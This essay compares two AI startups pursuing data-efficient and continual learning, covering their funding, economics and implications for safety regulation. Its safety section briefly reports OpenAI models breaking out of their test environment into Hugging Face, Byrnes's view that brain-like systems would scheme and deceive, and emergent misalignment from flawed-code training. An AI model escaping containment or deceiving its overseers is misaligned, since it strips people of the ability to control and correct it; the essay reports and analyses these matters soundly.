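Suppose the old skill is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, which the model does with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The new skill is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on the new answer, so gradient descent doesn't change it. It raises w₁ to 3 instead, which gives the right answer for the new skill, but the model now answers 4 on the old one. Changing w₂ to −1 as well would have made both answers correct.

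Researchers have several partial remedies. One is replay, in which the developer mixes old examples with the new ones. In this case, gradient descent would then find the values 3 and −1. But the developer has to keep the old data and process it again. With nine old tokens for every new one, each update takes ten times the computation.

Another remedy is to penalise changes to important parameters. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a version of this in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation, which trains the model to lower

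loss on the new skill + c × sum of [importance × (new value − old value)²],

where c sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all the parameters. If the loss is the squared error, and c times the importance is 1 for both parameters in the example, w₁ settles at 2. The model then answers 3 instead of 2 on the old skill and 2 instead of 3 on the new one, so it has half forgotten one and half learned the other. Large networks have many more parameters and can often avoid such a direct conflict. A developer can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones for each skill, but then new experience can't improve what the model learned before.

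Tworek emphasises a different difficulty, the fragility of training. A training run "explodes" and leaves the model useless unless engineers work hard to keep it stable. He notes that people rarely start talking gibberish because they have heard something new. Engineers can stop a failing run and go back to a saved copy, but that is much harder if the model is learning while customers depend on it.

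The model also needs a reliable signal of whether it did well, because without one, learning from every interaction could reinforce its own mistakes. Code can pass or fail its tests in seconds, but a novelist may wait years for a verdict, and Tworek thinks a company's founder may need five to ten years to find out whether the early decisions were good or merely lucky.

Data efficiency matters here because experience on the job comes slowly. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a customer's procedure and sees five a day, it takes 200 days. A model that is 100 times more data-efficient needs ten examples, which takes two days. So Core Automation probably needs data efficiency, its first aim, to make learning on the job, its second, useful. If Flapping Airplanes succeeded, its model could learn from ten examples but could still forget what it knew before.

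A later result weakens one of Tworek's arguments. He said in January that models become "hopeless pretty quickly" when their first approach fails, because they can't update what they know. By September, GPT-6 Astra could learn ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with its parameters fixed, so models can evidently recover from failure within a session. Tworek's case is stronger for skills that have to last beyond a single session.

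### Automating the research

Core Automation wants to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It also plans to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and network designs that scale better than the Transformer. *Core Automation*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes how the automation is supposed to work. A researcher hands an agent a repetitive job, such as surveying papers, setting up an experiment or finding a bug. People review the result, and what they learn goes into the next version of the agent.

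Tworek himself identified the main limit at an event described in AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, where he argued that verification becomes the bottleneck once agents produce more ideas than people can inspect. If a lab with 1,000 radical ideas has to spend $15 million on large tests of the few that pass a cheap test, then with 10,000 ideas of the same quality from agents, the large tests would cost $150 million, more than Core Automation is known to have raised. Automation is worthwhile only if the agents also get better at discarding bad ideas or at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

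This part of the plan is also the least distinctive. Google already uses AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves algorithms, across its infrastructure, and METR thought AI doing research was probably the main reason for Anthropic's recent acceleration. A small lab can rent capable agents, but so can other labs, and its largest competitors have better models that they haven't released.

### What Core Automation has raised

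The Information reported early in 2026 that Tworek was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for the lab, but its first round raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. Nvidia invested, and Sacra also lists Spark Capital and Accel as investors. Sacra says nobody has disclosed who led the round.

Weeks later, in May, the company was aiming for a valuation of about $4 billion. This was a target, although The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* has a headline announcing that the valuation had quadrupled. Sacra describes early talks about raising $300 million to $500 million at that valuation. In August, Axios (2026) found a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in which the company sought up to $500 million. The filing is stronger evidence than an anonymous source that the company was trying to raise money, but it doesn't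 show that the company succeeded. Core Automation does not appear to have announced a second round by early December 2026, so its confirmed total is still $100 million, less than a tenth of what Flapping Airplanes has raised.

### The two labs side by side

| | Flapping Airplanes | Core Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in data sought | 1,000 times or more | 100 times |
| Founders | Three people in their twenties, from Stanford and Neuralink | The former head of OpenAI's reasoning research |
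| Recruits | Many young newcomers, with some experienced researchers | Researchers from labs such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Main source of ideas | The brain, as evidence that better learning is possible | The limits Tworek saw in Transformers and reinforcement learning |
| AI as a researcher | Not a prominent part of the pitch | A central aim |
| Expected revenue | Selling technology that makes AI cheaper to use | Probably access to its models or automation software, in Sacra's view |
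| Published results | None known from the lab, though Ben Spector published GPU research at Stanford | None known from the lab |

Core Automation's data target is easier to believe. It would cut a training set of 30 trillion tokens to 300 billion, while Asher Spector's thousandfold reduction would leave only 30 billion. The best published saving on general text is 12.9-fold, so Tworek needs to do about eight times better and Spector almost 80 times better. Even 300 billion tokens is 1,500 times what Dwarkesh Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. But neither target specifies what the trained model should be able to do, and a hundredfold saving in learning one office procedure would be a much smaller achievement than the same saving in pretraining. Because Core Automation's target is nearer, a large lab is also more likely to reach it first.

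Tworek is less optimistic than Ben Spector about testing radical ideas cheaply. He compares the cost of AI experiments to that of Hollywood films, and suspects that continual learning remains unsolved because only a few rich labs can study it at the necessary scale, and they have been busy with other things. If he is right, Flapping Airplanes can better afford to act on his view than he can. But his view may apply to continual learning and not to data efficiency. Training on a small dataset is cheap, whereas forgetting may look quite different in a large model with thousands of skills to lose than in a small one.

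Some of Tworek's own reasoning favours Flapping Airplanes' approach to hiring. He says that 100 researchers who think alike amount to one researcher, yet he recruits from the labs he considers too similar. Flapping Airplanes looks for people whose views the industry hasn't yet shaped. But someone who has worked at a leading lab knows which ideas it tried and abandoned, and much of that is never published. Newcomers may spend months rediscovering those failures, or may succeed with an idea that the experts dropped too early.

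### Other neolabs, other bets

Several neolabs are trying to improve on today's models in other ways. Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is working on world models. Like Flapping Airplanes, Flourish takes inspiration from the brain, but it wants to save energy. Flourish is run by Thomas Reardon, a co-creator of Internet Explorer, and was seeking about $500 million in May, according to Stanciuc. A model could use very little energy and still need trillions of training tokens, so Flourish could succeed without making models more data-efficient.

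More of the recent money has gone to automated research. Axios (2026) reported that Mirendil, founded by former Anthropic researchers and others, raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation in June. In November it announced another $1 billion, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) describes how one researcher used AI agents to train a coding model from scratch. The agents ran the experiments, but the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. This fits Tworek's view that checking is the hard part.

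Discovery Loop, whose founders include the former Google AI leaders Jeff Dean and Quoc Le, raised a $1.2 billion seed round in December to build AI that runs experiments, according to Stanciuc's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (2026). The company has 43 people and says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), though that count doesn't measure how much the system has discovered. Dina's *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Noeri, founded by Stanford professors, raised its $110 million in November. Core Automation therefore has at least two better-funded rivals in automated research, besides the large labs.

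Nvidia has backed Flapping Airplanes, Core Automation, Mirendil and Noeri, and Kleiner Perkins has backed Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Nvidia's support is weak evidence for any particular idea, because these startups are also likely to buy its chips.

### If several succeed or fail together

Spreading money over many labs helps most when their chances are independent. Suppose that each of five labs has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

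1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

If all five depend on the same condition and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 10 percent. The expected number of successes is one half in both cases. The neolabs fall somewhere in between, because their methods differ but they all need processors and patient investors, and they all lose if the incumbents find the same improvements first.

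Several successes at once would be good for AI users but less good for the labs. If two companies found similar ways to save data within a few months, neither could charge much for its method, and the incumbents could probably copy or rediscover it. Tworek thinks a single research breakthrough could improve a model in every field at once and give its discoverer a powerful lead, but that lead depends on other labs not having the same breakthrough. Different kinds of success might be worth more together. For example, a robot that learned from fewer recordings and could also practise in an accurate world model might need very little real experience. If the automated labs did best, their agents might find the data-efficient algorithm that Flapping Airplanes is looking for, and the company's talent for spotting unusual people would matter less.

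A shared failure would be harder to interpret. The labs might run out of money before their ideas had a fair test, or the incumbents might improve so quickly that customers no longer cared about the difference. Neither outcome would show that machines can't learn the way people do. The evidence would be stronger if well-funded labs tried very different methods and every gain in efficiency disappeared in large models. But companies that keep their methods secret have little reason to publish what didn't work, so outsiders might never learn why the labs failed.

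## Would data-efficient AI repay the investment?

The founders' commercial case is that AI could do many valuable jobs for which little data exists, both in fields such as robotics, science and trading and within individual companies. IQ.wiki quotes Asher Spector as saying that AI is hard to fit into the economy because models are "much less data-efficient than humans". Ben Spector thinks the greatest value lies in new science that people aren't clever enough to do, rather than in cheaper labour. None of the founders has given a date for the first revenue.

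Smith says in TBPN Digest that a millionfold gain in data efficiency would make AI a million times easier to adapt, but this leaves out the other costs of deployment. Suppose an insurer wants a model to handle its claims, and training it takes 1,000 practice tasks. At $2,000 per task plus $2,400 for the computation to train on each one, training would cost $4.4 million. Connecting the model to the insurer's software and checking its work might add $1 million. A thousandfold gain in data efficiency would reduce the number of tasks to one and the total cost from $5.4 million to just over $1 million. A millionfold gain would save only about $4,400 more.

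Smith's rule can also understate the benefit, because some data can't be bought. Twenty-five years of daily prices, for example, covers only about 6,300 trading days. A method that could learn enough from those days would make an otherwise impossible project possible. But no method can learn what the data doesn't contain, and a kind of market crash that happens once a century may not appear in those 25 years.

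### What labs pay for expert data

The market for training data supports the founders' view that teaching a model new skills is expensive. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to train and evaluate AI models. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's figures from a company financial document, which put revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. About 91 percent came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts.

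Spending on experts comes to roughly $410 million in six months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. At $120 an hour, $410 million buys 3.4 million hours, or about 40 full careers of work.

Most practice tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and an unusually complex one can cost $20,000, according to Chris Barber and JS Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. The people they interviewed said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A more data-efficient model would therefore save labs time and effort as well as money.

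The $2,400 for computation is an estimate from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million tokens, and that the lab reuses the task in five training runs:

64 × 500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 5 = $2,400.

Mechanize uses the estimate to argue that labs should buy better tasks, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. But if the estimate is roughly right, using fewer tasks saves more on computation than on the tasks themselves, as long as the new method doesn't need many more attempts at each one.

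Expert data is still a small part of a large lab's budget. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments, which are simulated software in which models attempt tasks. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. If one lab spent both amounts, environments would make up about 5 percent of the total.

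Robot data is harder to price. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel mentions millions of hours of demonstrations but not their cost. If the operator and the robot together cost $50 an hour, 3 million hours would cost $150 million, most of Flapping Airplanes' seed round. A large company could pay that for a robot it expected to sell widely, but a factory automating one unusual job could not.

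### Patel's case for inefficient training

Patel thinks data efficiency may matter less to business than the size of the gap between humans and models suggests. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, because their working life would be too short and they could work on only one project at a time. A lab can train a model on all of that code at once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still make money.

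The arithmetic is simple:

cost per use = one-off training cost / number of uses + running cost.

The table shows the training part of this cost for a skill that takes $4.4 million to teach today.

| Number of uses | Today | 100 times less data | 1,000 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.44 cents | Less than 0.01 cents | Less than 0.01 cents |
| 1 million | $4.40 | 4.4 cents | 0.44 cents |
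| 10,000 | $440 | $4.40 | 44 cents |
| 100 | $44,000 | $440 | $44 |

Suppose each use saves the customer $50 of labour and costs $1 to run. Today's method pays for itself after about 90,000 uses. A method that needed 100 times less data would pay for itself after about 900 uses, and one that needed 1,000 times less after about 90. Data efficiency matters when the training cost per use is a sizeable fraction of the value of that use. It makes almost no difference for a task that people do a billion times.

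But rare tasks are not necessarily the more profitable market. A hundredfold saving cuts the cost of teaching a common skill by almost $4.4 million. For a rare skill with 10,000 uses, the same saving makes a project that nobody would have started worth $446,000 in profit. It takes about ten of these rare skills to match the saving on one common skill, so the founders' case depends on there being a great many rare skills.

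Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI tests to a standard list of 18,797 tasks in American occupations and finds that the tests cover only 924. If AI has yet to learn the rest, teaching them at $4.4 million each would cost about $79 billion. This figure is crude, because many of those tasks are physical, labs also train on private material, and Mercor has an interest in making the gaps look large. Still, the richest labs could afford that sum over several years, and most of these tasks are common enough to repay the cost of teaching them.

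Flapping Airplanes has a stronger market in tasks that each company does differently. Mercor's co-chief executive Adarsh Hiremath says a model can do well on a public test and still fail on "the systems, policies and edge cases" of a particular business. Patel partly agrees. He thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in a model's training, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

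Today's methods already compete for this work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that a company can start with a capable open model and train it further with a fraction of a leading lab's resources. Foody runs Mercor, which sells that service. A company can also avoid training costs by putting its manual and a few worked examples in an existing model's prompt. Processing them for each new job raises the running cost, but this hardly matters for a task with 100 uses. A data-efficient model has to beat both options, and its advantage over prompting will be clearest when the skill is too large or subtle to explain in a prompt.

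### If the new models cost more to run

Smith suspects that data-efficient models may be larger and no cheaper to run, which would matter most for common tasks. Suppose that the new model in the example costs $10 per use instead of $1 and needs 100 times less data. It saves almost $4.4 million in training but adds $9 to every use, so it is cheaper overall only for tasks with fewer than about 484,000 uses. For a task with a billion uses, it would add $9 billion in running costs.

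A company could avoid this with distillation, in which the large model learns a skill from a few examples and a small, cheap model is then trained to imitate it. The extra running cost may also shrink with time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of running AI at a given level of capability falls rapidly. That would make the lab's models cheaper to run, but also its competitors' models.

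### Who would capture the gain?

If Flapping Airplanes finds a much better training method, the large labs may benefit more than the company does. Asher Spector has said that a model should be able to use the whole internet but shouldn't need to. A method for training such a model would probably work even better with more data, and the large labs have more data, more processors and hundreds of millions of users.

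The labs might also find the method first. Patel says they plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, describes this kind of self-improvement as the company's core business plan. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. The company had $131 billion on hand, more than 100 times what Flapping Airplanes has raised in total.

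In the lab's favour, training methods may be harder to copy than data. Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks they catch up so quickly because better data drives most progress, and a rival can obtain such data by collecting a leading model's answers. Rivals can't get design details and training tricks this way. Labs try to protect their data by buying exclusive rights to practice tasks, which Barber and Denain found cost four to five times as much as shared rights. But exclusivity helps little if rivals can copy the skill from the finished model's answers.

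By the same logic, a rival could copy particular skills from a data-efficient model by collecting its answers, but not its ability to learn new skills from a few examples, which would be the valuable part. The method might still not stay secret for long. Researchers change jobs, and a convincing demonstration would show every other lab that the goal was achievable and worth a large share of its budget. The lead would last longer if the method depended on many hard-won details than if it depended on a single idea, which would be easier to leak or rediscover.

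Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom IQ.wiki lists as an adviser to Flapping Airplanes, rejects the idea that AI is too far along for a new research company to beat the incumbents. He heard the same thing when OpenAI started. OpenAI's success shows that incumbents can lose, but many other startups in the field failed. OpenAI also went on to raise vast sums for processors, and Flapping Airplanes might have to do the same.

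Success would also change the market for expert data. If labs needed 100 times fewer examples for each skill, Mercor would lose most of its sales unless labs began teaching about 100 times as many skills. Nvidia and XTX Ventures have invested in both Mercor and Flapping Airplanes, so gains on one could offset some of their losses on the other.

### Selling cheaper AI

The lab's October plan to sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies does not have to depend on solving data efficiency. Asher Spector called 10 percent more performance from each chip "tremendously economically valuable", according to Stanciuc.

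The claim holds up well. If each chip does 10 percent more work, a company needs about 9 percent fewer chips for the same work (1 − 1/1.1). A 9 percent saving on OpenAI's projected $19 billion is about $1.7 billion a year.

Mercor's investors valued it at about ten times its annualised revenue. At the same multiple, Flapping Airplanes would need $600 million a year to justify its $6 billion valuation. One customer of OpenAI's size could provide nearly all of that by paying a third of its saving. But few companies buy that much computation, and they employ engineers to make the same improvements, so the 10 percent saving would have to come on top of what those engineers achieve.

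The product also has competitors. Dina (2026), in *Sail raises $80M to make AI agents cheaper to run*, reports that Sail Research offers to run long tasks for as little as a tenth of the cost per token. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins led its funding round, and both have invested in Flapping Airplanes. Ian Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, describes Hyperstition, a company that generates fast chip software for many different models. He asks whether AI agents might soon do this kind of optimisation directly. If they can, a 10 percent gain will be hard to charge for because anyone will be able to get it easily.

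Barber also writes that Flapping Airplanes raised its $1 billion partly by demonstrating chip software that could train and run models efficiently while playing the video game Doom. At least some of the October money therefore backed software that investors could already see working.

### The valuation after the fall in AI shares

Investors valued Flapping Airplanes at $6 billion on 21 October, just before AI shares fell sharply. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. The same fall would cut Flapping Airplanes' valuation to $4.5 billion, but a private company's valuation normally changes only when it next sells shares.

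Private investors were still willing to fund startups. Mercor announced its $20 billion valuation five days after the Nasdaq's fall, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a running list of news, includes Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round in early December. Flapping Airplanes has little need to raise more money soon, since its new funding should support a couple of dozen people for years unless they begin training very large models.

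The fall matters more to what the company might eventually be worth. Cahn wrote only that progress towards AGI is "likely to be extremely valuable" and gave no figure. If investors think the lab has a 10 percent chance of success and would otherwise be worth nothing, it must be worth $60 billion if it succeeds for them to break even on average. That would require $6 billion a year in revenue at Mercor's multiple, or $8 billion at a multiple a quarter lower. Chip software alone is unlikely to bring in that much, so investors who assume those odds still need the data-efficiency research to succeed and the lab to keep a good part of the gain.

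## What would data-efficient AI change for safety and regulation?

Training today's leading models takes large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, so governments can find out who is using them. Governments could track a far more data-efficient AI this way only if it still needed a lot of computation. Steven Byrnes expects the decisive advance to need hardly any computation, while Samuel Knoche expects it to need more than today's models use.

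### Byrnes on a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working out almost anything. He thinks a different algorithm, closer to the brain's, will reach that level. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and, in his view, runs a single general-purpose learning algorithm. He argues that its design must be fairly simple because it fits in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers.

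Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level from scratch. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and told Knoche that data efficiency was a lesser reason. Flapping Airplanes could therefore reach its data target without confirming his guess.

Byrnes expects a sudden jump because of how the system would learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but imitation is a poor way to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero's developers needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes expects the new method to look irrelevant until late, then reach superintelligence within two years,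 with at most 30 person-years of further research. Its developers might not have released a product by then.

He thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could use it, and monitoring data centres would help only marginally. A leading group could slow down to test its system, but he expects this would gain months at best, and only if the group was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret.

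A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a new method would first become powerful on the largest machines. The commenter expected someone with a big cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Regulators would then have a chance to anticipate the first dangerous system, although that system might also shorten the wait for one that a gaming card could train.

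Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine, which now looks wrong. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution and still go unsolved for a long time. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge had proved it working with Claude. Language models at a large company might well find the better learning algorithm too, though that wouldn't stop it from spreading.

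### Knoche on paying with computation

Knoche accepts that some methods save both data and computation, such as training on cellular automata first. He expects researchers to use up these easy gains, after which further data savings will require more computation. In his view, training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times the computation the best consumer graphics card can supply. Compute governance, which means controlling AI by controlling access to large-scale computing, would therefore remain useful.

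Knoche is much less sure about how much hardware a finished model would need to run. Companies have good commercial reasons to make their models small, so a human-level model might fit on a gaming graphics card even if it couldn't be trained on one. He doubts it could improve itself much on that hardware, because serious further learning takes so much computation. But anyone who obtained a copy could still use its existing abilities, and rules on training would do little to prevent that.

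Large data centres don't guarantee gradual progress either. Another commenter on Knoche's essay noted that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central to every leading model during 2025 alone. A working prototype of a better learner could be scaled up just as fast.

Researchers could help settle the disagreement by reporting how much data each new method saves and how much computation it uses at several model sizes. The ensembles of Mandal and colleagues, which saved data but used much more computation, fit Knoche's view. A method that saved 100-fold on general text with no extra computation, and kept that saving in larger models, would support Byrnes's view. A program that first learned in virtual worlds on one graphics card and then learned to drive in 30 hours would support it even more. The absence of such results is weaker evidence against him, because he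 expects the method to look useless until shortly before it becomes dangerous. This makes his theory hard to refute, and would leave little time to respond if he is right.

### Computation thresholds in law

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training computation to identify the most powerful models. Under the EU law, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

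The standard estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens processed, shows how a data-efficient model could escape both thresholds. Suppose that a model uses all of its 1 trillion parameters for every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

With 1,000 times less data, the same model needs 1.8 × 10²³ operations. It stays above a threshold only if the new method uses much more computation on each token, for example by making many passes through the text or using a larger model.

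| Training run | Operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens, one pass | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion tokens, one pass | 1.8 × 10²³ | Below | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion tokens, 100 passes | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 10 trillion parameters, 30 billion tokens, 100 passes | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

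Even if Knoche is right about the minimum, a human-level system could fall below the EU threshold. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU threshold, and would cost roughly $7 million on H100s rented at $3 an hour. Knoche expects the real figure to be much higher, but his argument doesn't rule out a dangerous training run that is below both thresholds and affordable for a medium-sized company.

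The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. But officials must first learn that the model exists. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

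The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules depend on what a system does rather than on how much computation went into training it.

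The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size might keep up with a few large developers, but not with the tens of thousands that Byrnes imagines.

SB 53 also limits its strictest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the computation threshold must still publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. A research lab with no revenue would count as a smaller developer even if it had billions in funding.

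### Removing dangerous material from training data

One way to make a model safer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining.

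This protection depends partly on models needing a lot of data to learn. If a new model learned 1,000 times more efficiently, 300,000 tokens (about 225,000 words, or two or three books) might have the same effect as 300 million do now. At 100,000 times the efficiency, the attacker would need only a few pages. O'Brien and colleagues found a version of this problem in existing models, which could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a web search.

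Filtering mistakes would matter more too. If a filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous text, a model that learns 1,000 times more efficiently could get ten times as much from the remaining 1 percent as today's model would get from all the dangerous text. It might also use ordinary biology textbooks to work out some of what the filter removed, especially if Asher Spector is right that data-efficient models would reason better. The LittleLearner models barely got beyond their school curriculum, which suggests that working out missing knowledge is still difficult, but they were small and learned in the usual way.

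On the other hand, a small training set is easier to check. If a model needed only the 200 million tokens that Patel assumes for a person, 60 people working full time could read it all in about a month. They would need more than 12,000 years to read 30 trillion tokens. The advantage disappears if developers train a data-efficient model on the whole internet, which they would probably do if it made the model more capable.

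Safety tests before release have a similar weakness. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning may fail a test for a dangerous skill but learn the skill later. If a model could learn from a few examples, testers would need to measure how quickly it learns a dangerous skill as well as whether it already has it. They would also have to repeat the tests after release.

### Teaching values from fewer judgements

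Data efficiency could also make it easier to teach a model how to behave. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A thousandfold reduction would bring that down to 33 prompts. A developer could then ask a panel of doctors, ethicists or ordinary citizens to discuss each case at length, instead of relying on hurried judgements from contractors. People could also correct a model's unwanted behaviour with a few examples.

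But 33 cases leave most situations uncovered, so the model's prior would determine much of what it inferred from them. One mistaken judgement would also make up 3 percent of the examples. Existing models sometimes draw very broad conclusions from narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A more efficient learner might pick up a trait like this from far fewer examples, including ones an attacker had planted.

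A model can also understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models. If he is right, better learning would help a system predict which answers people approve of, but developers would still have to make it care about more than approval. Knoche is less alarmed, but he agrees that systems that plan inside a world model have different safety properties and that researchers should study these systems before companies deploy them widely.

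### What Flapping Airplanes has said about safety

Flapping Airplanes does not appear to have published a safety policy as of early December 2026. The founders' closest public comments come from their February interview with TechCrunch. Asher Spector said the lab should expect "unknowable, alien changes and capabilities" if it achieved thousandfold gains in data efficiency. He also said he didn't think AI was close to "God-in-a-box" and did not expect people to become obsolete within two years. Ben Spector was more cautious about how the public would encounter such systems, and approved of the way OpenAI had tempered the original GPT-4 before releasing it. These comments don't cover how the lab would test a new system or what would make it stop training one.

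Byrnes considers the search for a more powerful alternative to language models the most dangerous kind of AI research, and the lab's stated goal fits that description. He also complains that researchers doing this work often present it as good for safety, using words such as "robustness". The founders have mostly avoided that, and describe their work in terms of science and business. By his reasoning, the lab's secrecy keeps a powerful algorithm from spreading but also prevents outsiders from preparing for one. The original plan to "build in public" would have had the opposite effects.

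The lab has enough money to train models that the current rules would cover. At the same $3 an hour, a run at the EU threshold would cost a little over $20 million, and one at California's a little over $200 million. But if the research succeeds in the way Byrnes fears, the lab wouldn't need to spend that much on a single run.
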